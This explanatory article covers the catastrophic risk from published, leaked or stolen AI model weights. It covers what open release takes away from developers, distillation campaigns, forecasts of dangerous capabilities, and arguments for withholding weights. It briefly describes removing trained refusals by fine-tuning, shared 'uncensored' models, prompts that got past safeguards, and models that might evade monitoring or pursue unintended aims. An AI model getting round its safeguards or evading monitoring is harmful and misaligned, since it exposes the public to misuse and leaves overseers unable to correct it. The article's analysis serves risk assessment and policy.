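# Near-term catastrophic AI risk and the release, leak or theft of model weights

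## Model weights and how they leave a developer's control

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model responds to input. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's knowledge, which is why weights have become a matter of public policy. Some researchers expect AI to help people cause mass deaths or the breakdown of essential services within a few years, and they think the danger grows whenever a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model or loses them to a thief. Others think the danger is smaller or further off, and some hold that published weights make the world safer.

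### What a copy of the weights allows

Almost all of today's general-purpose models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, explains that training sets these strengths by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the connections when it makes mistakes. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the whole development costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, so someone who obtains them gets the model without paying to develop it.

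Running the largest models takes a good deal of hardware and skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that well-resourced actors therefore account for most of the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models (frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date). The paper's own account of tampering weakens this argument, because one skilled group can strip the protections from a model and pass the altered copy to many people. Those people then need only the hardware, which they can rent from a cloud company.

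A person with a working copy of a model can use it offline, with no outside record of the requests. A hospital might want this to keep patients' data on its own premises, and a criminal might want it to hide what they are doing. The person can also examine the model's internal workings, give copies away, and change the model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. Developers use it to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also add harmful abilities or remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and it can weaken that tendency by accident, even when the new data are harmless.

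### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code needed to rebuild the program, under a licence that imposes few conditions. Most developers that publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model. Some also attach conditions, as Meta does by restricting the use of its Llama models. Meta publishes the code for running these models but not the code for training them. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and has no limits on use. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with all three but with some limits on use.

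These differences matter a great deal for reproducing a scientific result but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run or alter a model.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the training happens on the developer's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats these arrangements as points on a spectrum with one sharp break, where the public can download the weights. Before that point, the developer can still change the filters, revoke access or shut the model down.

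In late 2026, the leading closed models come from the US companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). The main site for downloading weights is Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities.

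### What a host can do about misuse, and what ends with release

Safeguards against misuse include refusals, which are trained into the weights. Filters, monitoring and user bans are also safeguards, but they are part of the service that a developer builds around a model, and they work only when requests pass through that service.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are out |
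|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | The developer can withhold the model or admit only customers it has checked | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Trained refusals | They apply to every user, though some users find prompts that get round them | They last until a holder trains them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's machines | A holder can run the model without them |
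| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and trace patterns of abuse to accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The developer closes the account, though the user may open another | There is no account to close |
| Patches | A fix reaches every user at once | Each holder decides whether to adopt a new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off everywhere | Existing copies go on working |

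Closed developers do withhold models and ban users. In September 2026, Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). For models already in service, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards.

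Monitoring by a model's host can expose misuse, but it is partial and often late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had AI agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it. Anthropic could reconstruct this in detail because the group was using its service. But the group had already targeted more than 20 organisations and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals kept operating for about three weeks with a stolen AI access key. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own servers, its developer could not have monitored their use or closed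 their accounts.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had no way to reverse. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

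A government can also order a developer to suspend access to a model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The models were unavailable worldwide for 19 days and returned on 1 July with new safeguards, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). No order could have made the models unavailable worldwide if people had already downloaded the weights.

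A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. A site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, whereas publication is irreversible.

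Some safeguards still work after a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can supply filters and monitoring tools with the weights for others to build into their products. Users can trivially disable these tools, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the tools still help against accidents and against people with little skill. A developer can also act before release, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Such measures don't require continuing control over the model, so their value depends on how hard they are to undo.

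### Publication, leak and theft

Weights leave a developer's control through publication, leaks or theft. In publication, the developer lets anyone download them. In a leak, someone with authorised access passes them to people who were not meant to have them, as apparently happened in 2023 with LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. In theft, someone takes a copy without any right to it, and may be an intruder who breaks into the developer's systems or an employee who abuses their position. A leak can be hard to distinguish from theft by an insider, because the difference is whether the person was entitled to hold a copy.

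Someone who holds a model's weights can do the same things with them whether they were published, leaked or stolen, but how they got out affects the danger. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it, remove some of its knowledge, or decide that it is too dangerous to publish. Leaked or stolen weights may have had no such preparation, because their developer was relying on the filters and monitoring of its own service. They are also likely to belong to a more capable model. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason why they attract thieves, from amateur hackers to states.

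Publishing a model's weights spreads the model most widely, giving everyone access at once, including researchers looking for its flaws and companies trying to defend themselves. By contrast, a state that steals a model may keep it secret and use it alone, while the developer continues policing its customers and perhaps never learns of the theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, since a successful thief has little reason to announce the theft.

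### Distillation: copying abilities without the weights

A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through a process called distillation. Developers send a large number of requests to a stronger "teacher" model, collect its replies, and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company uses a rival's model as the teacher in violation of the rival's terms of service.

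In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Bans had limited effect because the services that resold access replaced each closed account with a new one. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

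The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model at the centre of that summer's US policy debate. China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

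These accusations call for some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its findings help to justify limits on chip exports to China, which it supports. At least one date in the agencies' advisory is also inconsistent. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September. These problems do not show that the campaigns didn't happen, and Anthropic reports that other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems. It is harder to establish how much of the student models' ability came from the campaigns.

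Distillation yields less than a stolen copy would. The student model picks up the abilities that the requests drew out, and its developer still needs a base model and the computing power to train it. Anthropic believes the teacher model's safeguards probably do not carry over, so the student may have the ability without the refusals. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copying takes place through the ordinary service. Hosts defend against it as they do against other kinds of misuse, chiefly by spotting suspicious patterns of requests and closing accounts.

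### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of vital services such as electricity or water. AI could contribute to such harm in two ways. In misuse, a person or state deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. This can happen without anyone intending it.

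Releasing weights directly affects the risk of misuse, since most of the controls in the table above exist to stop people with bad intentions. Its effect on loss of control is much less settled. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of the risks that open release makes worse, because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that it does so. That is a fair description of the evidence, but release could still make a loss of control harder to stop once it had begun. If a model turns out to be able to evade monitoring, everyone who has built on its weights inherits the flaw, and the original developer cannot repair or switch off every copy. Release could also make a loss of control less likely to begin, because some of the research into how models work and how to keep them doing what people intend requires direct access to weights, and publication gives that access to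 scientists outside the large companies.

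## How soon catastrophic capabilities could arrive

Losing control of a model's weights can lead to catastrophe only if the model can contribute to one, so much of the dispute is about when models will be able to. Most people who want the most capable models withheld expect dangerous abilities within a few years. Some critics expect them much later, and others doubt that a model that does well on tests will help a terrorist or a hostile state much.

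### A forecast from 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. His main concern in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) was biology. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the steps in weapons work that require specialised expertise and can't be looked up in a textbook. They found that the models available then could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably".

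Amodei then extrapolated from the growth in the power of AI systems, which he treated as roughly the product of three quantities: the number of chips used in training, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of each chip, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the training algorithms, which doubled yearly. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of 6 to 20 times a year. He saw "a substantial risk" that continued growth at this rate would enable AI to fill in all the missing steps by 2025 or 2026, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". In the same forecast, he said that bad actors could get round a responsible company's guardrails by building their own model, stealing one from a company's servers, or repurposing an open-source model once a powerful enough one existed.

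The forecast period ended in July 2026, and the record is mixed. Models gained biological knowledge faster than many specialists expected. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until 2030, but models had already done so in early 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapon. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

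Amodei was about right on how fast the relevant knowledge would improve. His stronger claim, that a model could supply everything an untrained attacker lacks, remains unproven. The trial doesn't refute it, because it used models from the very beginning of his forecast period. The condition about guardrails also makes the claim harder to judge. Anthropic and other developers did add guardrails, so the absence of a disaster could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that it was right and people acted on it. A cleaner test would need a model as capable as the best closed ones but without guardrails, which is roughly what a thief would have after stealing a closed model and removing its refusals.

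### The warnings of 2026

Amodei still thinks the danger is close. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models (quoted in Willison, 2026), he warned that people could misuse models "to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the US. He added that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Someone can therefore expect dangerous capabilities soon and still accept the publication of some weights.

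Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, testified at the same 2023 hearing. According to the record Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he said that many leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. He worried most that it could arrive within five years, which would give governments and scientists too little time to prepare. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged staff who care about safety to resign from the leading companies.

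Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. His estimate is one person's judgement and covers every route to extinction over the decade, so it can't be converted into a date when models become dangerous.

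The broadest statement came from more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, some of them senior executives, who published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) includes the full text and records that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

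The letter's signatories are concerned mainly because the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* calls this prospect an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems would build better AI systems, which would build better ones in turn, and progress could become too fast for anyone to check. The signatories have seen unreleased models, so their concern deserves some weight. But the letter is about research speeding up, and it gives no date for when a model will be able to help kill large numbers of people.

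### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how such a speed-up might go. It is a fictional narrative of the period from 2025 onwards, drawing on trend extrapolations, wargames and experience of working at OpenAI. In the story, a US company called OpenBrain uses each model to speed up work on the next. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased OpenBrain model that is the best in the world at the time, but OpenBrain soon has a much stronger successor. In one of the story's two endings, called "race", development continues at full speed and AI wipes out humanity.

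In the plot, the theft puts pressure on both governments, because each now believes the other is close behind and neither wants to pause. The theft therefore contributes to catastrophe even though nobody uses the stolen model to build a weapon.

The *AI 2027* authors chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, though their median estimates for human-level AI were somewhat later. They have since published regular checks on their forecast, and during 2025 they moved those estimates later again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Their timeline estimates then began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all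 its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

In November 2026, METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the *AI 2027* team's model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that progress was five months ahead of their scenario on this measure. They all now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over the best human team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance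 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also warn that if a US company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

These revisions show that the group moves its forecasts in both directions as evidence comes in. They also show how unstable the forecasts are, since one report brought the group's dates forward by a year or more. Outsiders can't properly check that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

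### From a trend to a date

The warnings differ in subject, but the argument about weights that people build on them usually has the same three steps. AI abilities are growing on a trend that researchers can measure. At some point the trend will cross a dangerous level, or threshold, first in a closed frontier model. After a lag, an open-weight model will reach the same level, and then anyone can have it. Put as a sum:

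**date of open access = date a frontier model crosses the threshold + capability lag**

Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model crosses the threshold in January 2028 and open-weight models lag eight months behind. The dangerous capability would then become openly available in September 2028. During those eight months, the closed developer's filters and bans would keep most people from using it, and governments would have time to strengthen their defences. Researchers have measured the lag in several ways, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

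The sum describes publication better than theft. A thief doesn't have to wait for open developers to catch up, and may not have to wait for the model's launch, since companies keep their strongest models in-house for a time. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China steals Agent-2 before its developer has released it. Theft may give access to only one state or gang, but it can do so with no lag.

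When progress is faster, the same lag in time also means a larger gap in ability. If some measure of ability doubles every 3.6 months, open models that are 7.2 months behind have a quarter of the frontier's ability on that measure. If it doubles every seven months, they have about half. Open models can therefore be much less capable than frontier models at any given time and still reach a fixed level of danger soon after them.

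The threshold is the hardest quantity in the calculation to determine. Researchers can plot a trend and measure a lag, but they haven't agreed on the point on any of their scales at which a model becomes able to contribute to mass deaths.

### What the length of a task measures

Forecasters cite METR's time horizon more often than any other trend. METR gives tasks of varying difficulty to an AI agent, which is a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own. It also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, showing how the agent's chance of success changes with the time a task takes humans. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

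METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which would multiply the horizon by about ten in a year rather than a little over three. They also found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

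At the current, quicker rate, models would reach every later milestone much sooner. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, a model would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in nine or ten months, compared with about a year and a half at the older rate.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), an analyst outside METR, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move a forecast earlier or later by only about four months. The trend itself could change if METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not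 have the data to check.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Growth in time horizons through that range was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart. This can't explain the rapid growth of 2026, because the best models' time horizons had passed half an hour by early 2025.

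A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 27 hours. This doesn't mean that it works unattended for 27 hours, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also differs from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. An attacker with unlimited attempts would therefore gain something from repetition, but the model would keep failing on many tasks.

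The tasks used to measure the horizon come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score most of them automatically. The horizon is therefore a fair guide to some of the work in a cyberattack but a poor guide to laboratory work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Biological weapons work depends partly on manual skill and visual judgement, so a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of when a model could guide a novice through it.

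METR also stresses that its human professionals have little background on each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has known a company's software for years would finish much faster, so for most jobs the horizon overstates what AI can do. This applies less to some kinds of misuse, since a hacker in an unfamiliar network also has little background.

Even forecasters who know the measure well have struggled to predict it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks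 that were long enough. The latest figure is 27 hours, so her original guess now looks close, although METR has since changed the tasks.

### Reasons to expect a slower arrival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the best-known case for a slower timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, making useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals, banks and courts face similar delays with AI, along with legal liability and a justified fear of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades, though they do not predict that models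 will stop improving.

They also doubt that test scores translate into useful work, and new evidence supports this doubt. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

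*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. Naam estimated from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks that the best model of September 2026 should manage, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human 26.7 hours. (This is close to METR's 27 hours by coincidence, as METR's figure is a measurement at 50% reliability.) The estimate was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's, so those figures were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

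The 133-fold gap would close in only seven doublings, or about two years, if performance on real work were growing as fast as the benchmark trend. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmarks between June and October 2026. However, four months is a short period. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead.

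The Forecasting Research Institute has the most systematic collection of longer estimates. In April and May 2026, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AI does so this century. The question covered the whole range of professional work and was not about weapons. A model could become very dangerous in one field long before it surpassed good lawyers, accountants and architects.

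The forecasts in this debate are hard to compare because hardly any two of them concern the same event:

| Forecaster and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Without guardrails, AI can fill in every missing step in biological weapons work | A substantial risk by 2025–26 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | More than 10% within a decade |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team without AI | 2027 |
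| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2028 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |

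Superforecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. In an earlier project, the institute asked people to predict models' scores on three standard tests by June 2025. Domain experts gave only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chances of models reaching the scores they did, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of predictions with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

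That record is a good reason to take short forecasts of capability seriously, but a weaker reason to accept forecasts of catastrophe, because Todd scored predictions about what models could do, not the damage people would do with them.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

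This supports the sceptics about today's models, but it will become less reassuring as models improve. If safeguards are doing little to reduce this particular risk, then losing them through the publication or theft of weights would add little to it for now. The review did not assess misuse by people, which is a separate risk.

### Narrow skills, general ability and real harm

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because people disagree about what a model needs before it can contribute to a catastrophe. In his testimony, Amodei treats a narrow set of skills as enough, because an attacker already has most of what is required and AI supplies the missing steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's results show that people can accept this and still expect general ability to take decades. Its biosecurity panel judged that recent AI abilities could already multiply the risk of a human-caused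 epidemic by two to five, while its other panel put broad professional ability more than twenty years away.

Computer security is the clearest case of a narrow skill developing before broader abilities. It is close to programming, which models do best, and a hacker quickly learns whether an attempt has worked. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026 known for finding software flaws, was good at this work before any model could run a business.

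The other possibility is that a large attack is a long chain of different jobs, and the model's weakest skill sets the limit. A five-stage plan works about 33% of the time if the model gets each stage right 80% of the time, and about 3% of the time if it gets each stage right 50% of the time. The odds are much better for attackers who can notice a failure and try again, which is often possible with software. In biology, a failed step may go unnoticed for weeks, and each attempt uses up materials and risks discovery. The attackers also have skills, so a model that is no help to a novice might still be decisive for a trained team that lacks one kind of expertise.

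If AI takes over AI research within a year or two, general and narrow abilities will arrive almost together, so the distinction between them hardly affects the date forecast in *AI 2027*. The forecast does depend on the speed-up continuing, which outsiders can't establish from Anthropic's redacted evidence.

The second disagreement is about how ability on tests turns into harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but it applies only partly to attackers. A criminal group needs no regulator's approval, doesn't fear being sued, and may be content with a tool that fails half the time. It still needs money, equipment, practice and secrecy, most of which a model can't provide. Slow adoption also hurts defenders. The organisations that must patch hospital computers or approve a new vaccine are the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change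 slowly, while a small gang can switch to a new model the day it appears.

AI has already been used to cause real-world harm through cyberattacks on a limited scale, as in an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, which Anthropic interrupted. For biology, the best evidence comes from trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. These trials take months to run and publish, and by then the models they tested are out of date. At the rate time horizons are currently doubling, models tested nine months before publication have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest models when the results appear.

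## The case for withholding and guarding weights

Developers usually have to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone has good evidence of how dangerous the model is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing them and being unable to rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can adjust such safeguards as it learns more, but not once it has published the weights.

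Some researchers conclude that once a model becomes dangerous enough, its developer should keep the weights private and make them hard to steal. They disagree about where that threshold is, and few of them object to publishing weaker models.

### From one release to many unwatched users

The case for withholding weights begins with the fact that a developer cannot undo the publication of a dangerous model. If it wrongly keeps a safe model private, it can still publish the model later, though people lose the benefits of using it in the meantime. This difference is a good reason to wait when better evidence is on its way. The reason weakens as the wait lengthens and the lost benefits add up, and it weakens much further once a competitor publishes an equally capable model.

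Once a model's weights are published, anyone with modest skill can remove its trained refusals, and some open-weight models hardly refuse anything even before that. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind the leading US models of the time on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that many developers of open models have included few significant guardrails.

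People also share models that someone has already altered. In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on safeguards, described searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored". He found about 7,000 models that users had deliberately stripped of safeguards. The figure shows how common the practice is, but we can infer little from it about how capable those models are or what people do with them.

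Misuse is also harder to monitor when the weights are open. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks sexual abuse images of children. It found that offenders prefer open models for generating such images because they can work offline on their own devices, with little chance of detection. A terrorist would have the same reason to choose an open model, and the police would lose the warning that a suspicious account might have given them.

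Finally, publication greatly widens access to models without refusals, filters or monitoring. It does little to widen access to AI in general, because at least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. While a model is closed, only some of the developer's staff have unguarded access, though users who find a way round the safeguards have it in part. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose prompts that got round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the models' developers can block such prompts once they know of them. After publication, anyone able to run the model can do so without safeguards.

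### A worked illustration

Suppose that N people want to cause a disaster and have an unguarded model, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. These figures are invented. Each person has a 99.9% chance of failing. If the chances are independent, the probability that everyone fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself N times, and the risk of at least one disaster is what remains:

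**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N**

With 10 such people the risk is about 1% a year, and with 1,000 it is about 63%, even if none of them is more skilled or determined. The copies also can't be recalled, so the risk continues in later years. Unless defences improve, a risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

The formula depends on assumptions that are probably false. It treats users' chances of success as independent, but they all use the same model, so if it gives one of them bad advice about a crucial step, it gives that advice to all of them. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the model is good enough to give each user a 1% chance of success, and a 90% probability that it is useless. The average chance per user is still 0.1%, but with 1,000 users the yearly risk of at least one disaster falls from 63% to 10%. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected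 number of disasters is still one a year, with a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about ten.

Users also differ in ability. Most people who would like to commit mass murder lack the training, materials, money or patience to do it. If ten users each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding and everyone else has a one-in-a-million chance, then adding 990 other users to those ten raises the chance that at least one succeeds only from about 1% to 1.1%.

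| Ill-intentioned users | Independent chances of 0.1% each | 10% probability that the model is any use | Only ten users are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1.1% |
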